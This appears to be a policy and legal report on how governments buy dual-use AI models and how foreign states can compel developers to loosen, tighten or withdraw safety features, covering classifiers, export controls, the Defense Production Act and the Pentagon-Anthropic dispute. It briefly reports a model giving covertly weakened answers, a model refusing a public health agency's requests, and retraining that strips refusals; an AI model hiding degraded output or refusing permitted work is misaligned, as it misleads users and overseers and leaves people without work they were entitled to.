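# Government purchasing of dual-use AI and the risk that a foreign state compels changes to its safety features

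## Dual-use AI, its safety features and who can change them

Dual-use AI is an AI model or tool that serves both civilian users and military or intelligence users. Governments buy a great deal of it, mostly from a few companies subject to United States or Chinese law. A buyer in any other country therefore relies on a product that a foreign government can influence through courts, licensing or pressure. Compulsion is a legal order, or a credible threat of one, that makes a developer change, restrict or withdraw a model. It is foreign compulsion when it comes from a state other than the buyer's own. Much of this pressure affects the model's safety features, meaning whatever limits what the model will do.

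Two parts of the same government can use one general AI model for different work. A welfare office might use it to draft letters telling claimants why a payment has gone down, while an army intelligence section might use it to condense a night's reports to a page. Both may be running the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and neither task obviously needs a special military version. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has said that Claude is used extensively across the US Department of War (the Pentagon) for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. It also sells Claude to the general public.

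The term "dual-use" can confuse officials because its meaning has changed. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which applied it in the 1990s to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful purposes. Export-control officials now use it for anything with both civilian and military uses, as this report does. AI developers often use it more broadly. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) treats a question about virology as dual-use because the answer might help to make a medicine or a weapon, whoever asks it.

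### Why buying a model is unlike buying a weapon

An army has much more control over a howitzer it buys than a ministry has over a general AI model. The army writes the specification, tests the gun, accepts it and keeps it. The difference is partly one of degree, because modern weapons also tie their owners to the maker for software and spare parts. But the developer of a general model writes the specification itself, for a world market in which any one ministry is a small customer, and continues to change the product after the sale.

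Anthropic changed the safeguards on its Fable 5 model within two months of release. It released the model on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. By 7 August it had cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The June safeguards also blocked requests to find security vulnerabilities in software. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version allows that work but still refuses to develop attacks that exploit the vulnerabilities. A ministry that tested Fable 5 in June and signed a contract in the autumn would therefore have bought a product with different safeguards from the one it tested. Defence procurement is slowly adapting to such changes. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that states are moving to more iterative purchasing, working more closely with suppliers, and trying different ways to get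 assurance that a system is lawful, safe and reliable.

Who can change a model also depends on whose machines it runs on. Boulanin and colleagues mention DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, which has declared its opposition to any combat use of its products. Armies in Ukraine and elsewhere have used them on a massive scale anyway, since the company no longer controls a drone once it is sold. A model that runs on the developer's own servers remains under the developer's control. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a framework for governments making that choice, warns that a vendor may change prices, alter performance or suspend the service without notice.

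When the customer runs the model itself, control over changes can shift from the developer to the customer. Anthropic told a US appeals court that it can neither monitor nor shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Anthropic was describing its own product in a case where lacking that power helped its position, but its account fits the general rule that whoever operates the machines decides which changes to install.

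### Four layers of safety features

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical disclosure released with Fable 5, also covers a second product, Mythos 5, which has identical weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. A buyer therefore can't learn much about what a product will refuse to do from the name of its underlying model.

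**Trained refusals** are the deepest safety feature because they are part of the model's weights. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and changing that behaviour takes more training, which only someone holding the weights can do. For a closed model that is the developer, and the change normally arrives with a new version. For an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, anyone with the hardware and some skill can train the refusals away. A developer can also make a quicker, shallower change by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that its app places ahead of each conversation. Anthropic did this when tests showed that a new model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The rewrite dealt with most of the problem, and Anthropic left the retraining to future releases. A customer would probably miss either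 kind of change unless the developer announced it or the customer reran a fixed set of test questions.

**Classifiers** are separate programs that read requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Whoever runs the service can replace one in a few weeks without changing the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cybersecurity classifier that the company trained between 12 and 30 June. Loosening the biology classifier took "several weeks", in which staff revised its written rules, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained it. Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and most adjustments widen or narrow that margin.

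A customer would usually notice when a request is blocked, but it can't see where the line between allowed and blocked requests runs, or when that line moves. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to a less capable model, and the user sees a message naming that model. An agency that connects its software to Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a category code, and the task stops there unless the agency's programmers have chosen or written a fallback.

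A developer can also hide a restriction from users. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI systems, and its system card stated that this was "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected within hours, and that the company apologised and made the limit visible. The incident was small and quickly corrected, but the limit came to light because Anthropic had disclosed it in one paragraph of the 319-page system card. A government buyer could not count on such a disclosure if the developer were under an order that forbade it.

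**Account and access checks** determine who may use which version. The developer controls them, as does any cloud company or reseller through which the customer gets access. They are the fastest technical layer to change because closing an account requires no model training. A customer notices at once if it loses access, but it cannot tell whether someone else has gained access to a less restricted version. These checks also involve monitoring customers. With Fable 5, Anthropic required customer data to be retained for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. A welfare office might accept that after consulting its data protection officer, but an intelligence service would be very unlikely to. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic offered eligible customers an exemption.

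**The usage policy** is the developer's written set of rules on what customers may do with a model. The developer can change it quickly, subject to the contract, and a customer that reads the developer's notices will know. A large enough customer can negotiate different rules for itself. The weakness of this layer is enforcement. If the model runs on a closed military network that the developer can't see into, the developer has to trust the customer to follow the policy. Rosen argues in *Expert Comment* (Oxford, March 2026) that companies have been using such policies to fill a gap that legislators left open, and that contract terms can't replace proper rules on military AI. That seems right, though a buyer that signs this year needs the contract terms anyway.

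### Looser, tighter or gone

A state can demand that a developer loosen a model's safety features, tighten them or withdraw the model. All three came up in the United States in 2026.

Early in the year the Pentagon pressed four US developers to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Its dispute with Anthropic over this was still in the courts in late August, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) shows. A senior official told Axios that the uses Anthropic wanted to bar had wide grey areas, and that it was unworkable for the military to negotiate each use with a supplier or to find out mid-task that Claude had blocked something. This is a practical concern for any army, including that of a state that worries about American leverage. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift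 the ordinary guardrails for their Pentagon work. Their agreement did not change what a foreign ministry gets from those companies, but it means that looser arrangements exist for one government, and other customers may have no way to check which arrangement applies to them.

The cybersecurity classifier of June 2026 is an example of a safety feature being made stricter. Anthropic trained it while working closely with the US government, which then lifted its export controls on Fable 5. Anthropic describes this as cooperation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, which sounds more like a condition (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). By the company's figures, the new classifier stops the bypass that had worried officials in over 99%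 of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which affects customers in every country, although the government involved was that of the United States.

On 12 June 2026, a US export order barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day.

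The same demand can affect the two customers in the earlier example very differently. A stricter cybersecurity classifier makes no difference to someone drafting benefit letters, but it may severely hamper an army team that looks for flaws in its own networks. If the developer loosened the refusals on self-harm, or on profiling people by ethnicity, the welfare office could face a scandal while the army might never find out about the change. An assessment that covers only one of the two users will miss risks to the other.

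### Producer states and dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the states that host the leading developers "producer states". In practice these are the United States and China, which they estimate have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They call all other states "dependent states", to varying degrees. A producer state has legal power over a leading developer, while a dependent state relies on models made under another state's law. The two can be close allies, as the United States and Britain are.

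China's position looks different because several of its developers publish their weights, and no government can recall copies that others have already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could still restrict the next generation of models. A state that relies on Chinese open-weight models as insurance against US interference may then be left with an increasingly outdated model.

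An ally's lawful order can do damage, mostly because the ally is focused on a different problem. The US government issued the June order because it was worried about cyberattacks, and it had an ordinary duty to act if it believed the evidence. The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so everyone lost access to the models. At first there was no exemption for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that existing plans for supplier failure did not address this case, because the supplier had not failed but was obeying the law, and no engineering on its side would have restored the service. Anthropic disputed the evidence and the procedure, but said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set out in statute.

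A government can also be harmed through a third company. The UK Ministry of Defence gets Claude mainly through Palantir, a US software firm, so the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic left the UK potentially exposed, even though both parties and the contracts were American. Rosen lists the questions this raised for allies: whether they could lawfully keep using the model in shared systems, who would pay to remove it, and by when.

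Wei and Shu (2026) make the general version of this argument in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. Even without bad intent, a supplier can shape what an army does by writing restrictions into the product, by updating it, by being able to withdraw it, and by knowing more than the customer about how it works. Over time, procurement staff also come to expect whatever the dominant product allows. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it doesn't measure the size of these effects, but each is easy to recognise in the events of 2026.

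### What the buyer is after

The buyer wants to keep the safety features it has tested, receive uninterrupted service, and control how the AI is used under its own law. These aims conflict more than procurement documents usually show.

Staying on one fixed version preserves the tested safety features, but also every weakness that attackers later find. Switching to a second model when the first becomes unavailable keeps the service running, but the second model's refusals and classifiers may be quite different. Wei and Shu note that a system that stops when its model becomes unavailable may be safer than one that carries on, but it is brittle if nothing can replace the model. Lawful control can also conflict with the other two aims. A parliament may authorise a use that the developer's policy forbids, and the developer may then refuse to supply the model. An army may run the model on its own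 machines to be free of the developer, but it then loses the monitoring that would have caught misuse by its own staff.

Governments could keep military systems off commercial models altogether. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argued that this may be necessary, partly because such models give attackers more ways into military systems. But good enough replacements are hard to find. A senior administration official who told Axios that the Pentagon might drop Anthropic conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be hard, because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

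## Finding out which governments can compel a developer

Finding a replacement model takes time, so a buyer needs to know before signing which governments could have its model changed or withdrawn. An order can reach the developer, the cloud company that runs the servers, a reseller, or the engineers who maintain the model, and these may come under different states. For each of those states, the buyer has to work out what the law lets it demand, whether the supplier could tell anyone about the demand, and who could contest it. The United States is the obvious place to start because most leading models are American and, as far as the public record shows, no other government's order has taken a leading model offline worldwide.

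### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president direct private industry for national defence. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which was refusing to drop its contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reports that the Pentagon never invoked the Act. The threat led lawyers to ask how far a law written for factories applies to an AI model. The analysis here mostly follows *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026).

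Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Act. Its priorities power lets the government move its order ahead of a company's other work, and agencies use this regularly, for software as well as hardware. The compelled-contracting and allocation powers go much further, letting the president make a company accept a contract it doesn't want and distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary. During the Korean War the government rationed aluminium and copper this way, and in the coronavirus pandemic two administrations redirected vaccines and test kits. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented how rarely presidents have used the allocation power since Korea. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide its limits.

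Suppose the Pentagon wanted only priority access, using the same Claude as everyone else but with its requests at the front of the queue. Nobody seriously disputes that the priorities power covers this, and the model would not change. A foreign ministry using the same service might get slower answers or lower usage limits, most likely during a crisis, when its own staff would also be relying on the model. Some allies could benefit, though, because Britain, Australia and others have security-of-supply arrangements with the Pentagon that let them ask for priority on their own defence orders.

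The Pentagon probably demanded the same Claude without Anthropic's usage policy. The government would argue that this does not change the product, because the weights and capabilities are identical and only the terms of sale differ. It would also argue that the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no one a Claude without them.

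That reply matters because a Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), lets a company turn down a priority order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. A company can also refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, which seems to help Anthropic as well. But Commerce, which is part of the same government as the buyer, can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government here, though he treats the question as open.

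An order to retrain Claude to remove the refusals from its weights would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some US agencies have said the Act can force a company to make things it doesn't ordinarily make, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to write that clearly, and it didn't. The Supreme Court has lately been suspicious of agencies that find vast powers in vague statutes, and it struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs on that reasoning. The government does have one argument from the text, because the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, and its lawyers could describe retraining that way.

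The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, finding that the government wanted an authority Congress had chosen not to give it. A magistrate judge in California did order Apple to help with the phone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, but the FBI found another way to unlock it and dropped the case, so no appeal court settled the question. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that fills gaps. The Defense Production Act expressly grants the power to compel, so the Pentagon would have a stronger legal case than the FBI did. A judge might still refuse to make a company build something so much at odds with its own product.

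Forcing Anthropic to retrain a model would also raise a free-speech objection. If training decisions are editorial choices, then requiring the company to remove its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would make it express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. It is unclear whether it would cover a model's refusals.

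A foreign buyer needs to know whether an order would affect only the Pentagon. A change to the Pentagon's contract needn't affect other customers' contracts. Retraining would produce new weights, and the developer would have to decide whether to keep them separate from its commercial model. It would have good commercial reasons to do so, but maintaining two versions costs money, so the buyer should ask the developer what it would do.

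Rozenshtein expects that a developer served with a formal order would comply under protest, because refusal carries criminal penalties, and ask a court to block the order within days. A government may never need to issue one. Baker observes that having a power available is sometimes leverage enough, which is why a credible threat counts as compulsion. The government's case is still reasonable. A state that comes to depend on one company's product in wartime will want some way to insist on getting it, and many countries keep requisition laws for this purpose. Hegseth weakened his own version of the argument by calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk while claiming that its technology was too important to do without.

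The Act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. When Hegseth made his threat, it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records that the president signed a stopgap budget law on 2 September. Section 2004 of that law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended the Act to 11 December and changed nothing else. Title I therefore remained in force unchanged, with no mention of AI.

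Its survival past 11 December was still unsettled on 3 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were preparing to combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill but had yet to release a text. A lapse would offer a buyer little comfort. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals and two recent gaps, one of about ten months in 1990–91 and one in October and November 2025. During a gap, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts, but the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place orders under rated contracts they already hold.

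A longer-term bill would narrow the Act somewhat. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must currently find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence before using Title I. That test is hard to apply to a model, because copying the weights costs almost nothing but the computing power to run them is scarce. The bill would also confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, and would extend the Act to 2031. A House committee backed it by 41 votes to 0, but the Senate had no matching bill in mid-August. Presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely, so the new limit might not constrain them much.

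The same committee voted 25 to 16 against a proposal written with Anthropic in mind, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The proposal would have stopped agencies from blacklisting firms that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens.

### Export controls on a model

The Defense Production Act lets the US government claim a product for its own use. Export controls are the more direct danger to a foreign buyer because they keep foreigners from getting the product.

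The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department normally publishes rules and a list of controlled items, and exporters then apply for licences. It can act much faster by sending one company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on certain exports immediately and without the usual public consultation. The chipmaker Nvidia received such a letter in 2025 about sales to China.

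The rules also cover people inside the United States. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco gets access to controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents are exempt. A control on a model can therefore prevent some of the developer's staff from accessing it, possibly the people who would fix the problem that worried the government.

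Commerce issued its order of 12 June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an is-informed letter, which required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

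How well this law fits depends on what Commerce was controlling. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the weights, the outputs and access to the running model separately. The law fits the weights best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a ministry in another country uses Fable 5 over the internet, so a control on weights alone would affect the company's foreign staff but hardly affect its customers. Dangerous outputs might also qualify, since the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack could meet that definition. Commerce would still have to explain why it blocked every use of the model by foreigners, including the great majority that produce no dangerous outputs. Its best answer is that Anthropic's filters weren't good enough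 to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether that was true.

The sharpest dispute is over access itself, and whether anything is exported when a customer abroad sends a question to a server in Virginia and gets an answer back. Commerce issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and cloud companies built their businesses on that. All three opinions were still on its website when it sent the June letter. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and that applying the military-intelligence regulation to every foreigner in every country has no precedent.

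The facts support the government's position better than the precedents do. Mayer Brown accepts that public information about these models' capabilities gives some basis for fearing that hostile intelligence services will use them, and Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "at least" facially plausible. A buyer can reasonably complain that there is no published standard, because without one it can't predict which model will be next.

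The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would settle the question of access by giving Commerce explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it was still pending on 30 June. It will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Critics of the June letter cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used, since Congress would otherwise have no reason to grant it. The argument is fair but probably not decisive, because courts tend to give little weight to bills that haven't passed. If the bill becomes law, future orders against foreign users will be much harder to challenge.

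These orders are already difficult to challenge in court. The 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the court review that most federal agencies face, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its authority altogether or violated the Constitution. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but a customer sued. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, argued among other things that the order went beyond the statute. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, which may leave the court with little to decide. A foreign ministry in Legion's position would also have to decide whether to sue an ally in the ally's own courts.

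Commerce doesn't have to publish an is-informed letter. People learned of the June letter within hours because Anthropic announced it and because Fable 5, which was open to the public, stopped working. A letter that required a licence for one obscure feature, or for customers in one country, might go unnoticed.

### Requests without an order

Some government pressure on developers leaves no legal record. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days with certain advanced models before release, so officials can look for cybersecurity risks. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. Later that month, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a limited group of approved organisations. OpenAI did so, shared the list of participants with the government, and described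 the arrangement as a short-term step towards a wider release.

The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary, given what happened to Anthropic that same month, and the doubt seems justified. Anthropic had shown its model to the government before release and received an export order anyway, so OpenAI knew when it received the request that Commerce was willing to issue such an order. There are reasonable grounds for a phased release of a model with strong hacking abilities, and a developer may well agree with them. But a foreign buyer is worse off than under a formal order, because it has no licence to apply for or decision to appeal, and it may not find out that officials helped choose who got the model first.

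An official should therefore ask a supplier whether any government has had early access to the model, and whether the developer has changed or delayed a release after talking to one. Asking whether the developer has received an order is less useful, because the truthful answer in such a case is no.

### Chinese, British and Australian powers

**China** has the broadest duty to assist, at least on paper. Article 7 of its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. The law requires no court order and doesn't list what agencies may ask for. How far the duty goes in practice is disputed. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun concluded, in an opinion for the telecoms company Huawei, that Chinese law gives the state no power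 to order backdoors in equipment. Article 8 also requires intelligence agencies to respect lawful rights. Foreign governments mostly reply that a Chinese company couldn't refuse a serious request, whatever the text means. Article 27 allows people to report abuses by intelligence staff, but the state itself handles those complaints, and a foreign buyer has no realistic way to take the matter to court.

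For AI models, China's content rules matter more from day to day. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms national unity. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it and correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model. Retraining is therefore a standing legal duty in China, while a government order to retrain would be at the edge of legality in the United States. A technical standard issued in 2024 sets thresholds for developers' tests of their models. A model must refuse at least 95% of a bank of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a second bank of harmless questions.

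These measures don't apply to services that are unavailable to the public in China, so a developer could in principle train a different model for export. In practice, models that buyers download can have the same limits. After DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, users who ran their own copies found that it still avoided some political subjects or gave the Chinese government's position on them. The US company Perplexity retrained a copy to remove this behaviour within weeks. A buyer of a Chinese open-weight model should therefore assume that compulsion has already affected the model. The buyer can test for the effects and train some of them away, but access to later versions is less certain, since China's list of export-restricted technologies has included some kinds of AI since 2020.

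Britain's main power is in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister can serve a technical capability notice on a telecommunications operator, including one based abroad, requiring it to maintain the ability to hand over data when it receives a warrant. That can include removing encryption the company itself has applied. A judicial commissioner, who is a senior judge, must approve the notice first. The company can ask for a review, but it can't reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission. Since 2024 the government has also been able to require certain companies to warn it before making product changes that would reduce its access.

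In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted iCloud backups worldwide. Neither side confirmed it. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused to keep the existence of the case secret. The United States then pressed Britain over the order, and in August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped it. By October newspapers were reporting a second order, this time limited to British users' data.

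The example has two lessons for AI. A company under a secret order may protect most of its customers by removing a safety feature from the rest, who notice the loss but aren't told why. Pressure from an allied government also seems to have influenced Britain more than the court case did. A technical capability notice is meant to provide access to data, so it suits obtaining stored conversations much better than changing what a model refuses to answer. A separate power, the national security notice, looks more flexible because it lets a minister require any specified steps the minister considers necessary for national security. The Act defines "telecommunications operator" broadly, but whether the term covers a model developer has not been tested in public.

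**Australia's** Assistance and Access Act 2018 applies more easily to AI companies. It covers anyone who provides an electronic service with users in Australia, or who develops software for one. Agencies can ask for voluntary help or order a company to use capabilities it already has. With the agreement of two ministers, they can also order it to build a new one. Disclosing an order without permission can bring up to five years in prison, though a company may publish how many it has received over a period of at least six months. A company can contest an order to build a new capability before a panel of a technical expert and a retired judge, and some court review remains possible.

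Australian law also contains a limit that the American powers lack. No notice can force a company to build a systemic weakness into a form of electronic protection, or stop it from repairing one. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology, rather than one aimed at a particular person's device or account. Technology companies complained at the time that the distinction was too vague to rely on. For an AI model, the limit would probably protect an encryption or login system that all customers share. It is much less clear that a model's refusal to discuss explosives counts as "electronic protection". A government that wanted to give its allies some reassurance could copy the Australian limit and extend it explicitly to a model's safety features.

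No British or Australian notice is publicly known to have altered an AI model, but given the secrecy rules, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Ordinary regulators can also act, much more openly. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month. That order applied only in Italy, whereas an order from the state where a developer has its servers and staff can affect all its customers.

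### A worked exposure register

An exposure register puts these findings on one page, with a row for each product. In the example below, a mid-sized US ally is considering three fictional options. Fernhill is an American company that sells access to a model hosted on its own servers. Lanting is a Chinese open-weight model that the defence ministry would download and run itself. Osterby is a domestic firm that trained its own model but rents computers from an American cloud company.

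| Product | Seat | Hosting | Powers that apply | Secrecy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernhill | United States | Fernhill's servers in the United States | Defense Production Act; export controls; informal requests | Fernhill can probably disclose an export letter, but not classified work; an informal request may leave no record | Fernhill can apply for a licence or sue; the buyer mostly depends on diplomacy |
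| Lanting | China | The ministry's own data centre | Content rules, already trained in; intelligence and export laws for later versions | The developer must keep intelligence requests secret | No realistic one in court; the buyer can retrain its copy or keep the old version |
| Osterby | Buyer's own country | American cloud, with servers in the buyer's capital | The buyer's own laws over Osterby; US law over the cloud company | The order would go to the cloud company, so Osterby might not know of it | The buyer's courts can reach Osterby, but not the US order; Osterby can move its weights elsewhere |

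Officials are most likely to get the Osterby row wrong, because a form that recorded only the supplier's nationality would mark it as safe. The American cloud company remains under US law even when its servers are a few streets from the ministry, and the Remote Access Security Act, if Congress passes it, would give the US Commerce Department more power over this kind of service. Osterby has an advantage over Fernhill because it holds its own weights and can move them to another host. The register should record how long that move would take and whether Osterby has ever tried it.

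For Fernhill, the buyer should also record where the support staff are and which passports they hold, since a deemed-export rule could suddenly remove some of them. Lanting looks the most independent once installed, but the ministry may well be running it on American chips, and buying more of them would also need US export approval.

The register should also show how likely each power is to matter, because a long list of statutes otherwise makes every supplier look equally bad. Each power can be marked *used*, *threatened* or *no known use*. Export controls on a model and China's content rules have been used, Title I of the Defense Production Act has been threatened, and the British and Australian notices have no known use. Those notices would belong in the register if a supplier had its seat or servers in those countries. Each entry should include the date someone last checked it. An entry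 made in August would have listed the Defense Production Act as expiring on 30 September, while one made in October would have listed 11 December. If a supplier won't answer a question, the official should record "declined to answer" rather than "none", because the two mean very different things to someone reading the register after an order arrives.

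## Deciding who sets the limits on civilian and military use

With an exposure register, a government knows who could change its model. It still has to decide what its own staff may do with the model and who resolves disputes over uses that are legal but troubling. It has four options. It can put an any-lawful-use clause in the contract, which permits every lawful use regardless of the developer's usage policy. Alternatively, it can accept the developer's policy, ask its legislature to write limits into statute, or buy separate civilian and military products on different terms.

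The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best test of these options so far, because the two sides agreed on nearly every use of the model and still couldn't sign a contract.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

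The Pentagon seemed content with this. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 its AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted every usage restriction removed. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all the department's contracts for AI services, in a memorandum requiring them to include "any lawful use" language. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, spent the winter exchanging draft clauses by email.

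Two incidents came up repeatedly in the argument. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael still took the executive's question as a warning that the company might be unreliable in wartime.

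On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier's product from government systems and related contracts, or invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused on the 26th.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he signed formal designations under two statutes. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

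### Any lawful use

Under an any-lawful-use clause, the government's own lawyers and commanders decide the hard cases, and where the law doesn't address a use, they can go ahead. The Pentagon's main argument for this is that a commander has to know a tool will work before relying on it. A crew defending a ship against incoming missiles has no time to call the supplier for an exception. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans.

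Anthropic replied that its two bans existed only on paper, since it had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The government produced no evidence against this. It eventually stopped claiming that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might tamper with a later version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it, and the Pentagon chooses when to install it.

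That answers most of the worry about a deliberate shutdown but is less convincing about refusals. No set of tests can cover every request made in a war, and a cautiously trained model may refuse one that nobody tested.

The Pentagon also argued that elected governments should set military policy. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because the armed forces then can't be sure what they have. The democratic principle is hard to dispute, since Amodei is not an elected official, but it mainly supports the government's right to buy from someone else. Anthropic never contested that right, and Amodei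 repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

An any-lawful-use clause fails when the law sets few clear limits. US agencies can buy Americans' location and browsing records from data brokers, and the courts have not settled when this requires a warrant. Under the clause, an agency's own lawyers would decide when it does, quite possibly in secret.

The main US limit on autonomous weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without approval from Congress, so the limit could change without any change to the purchase contract.

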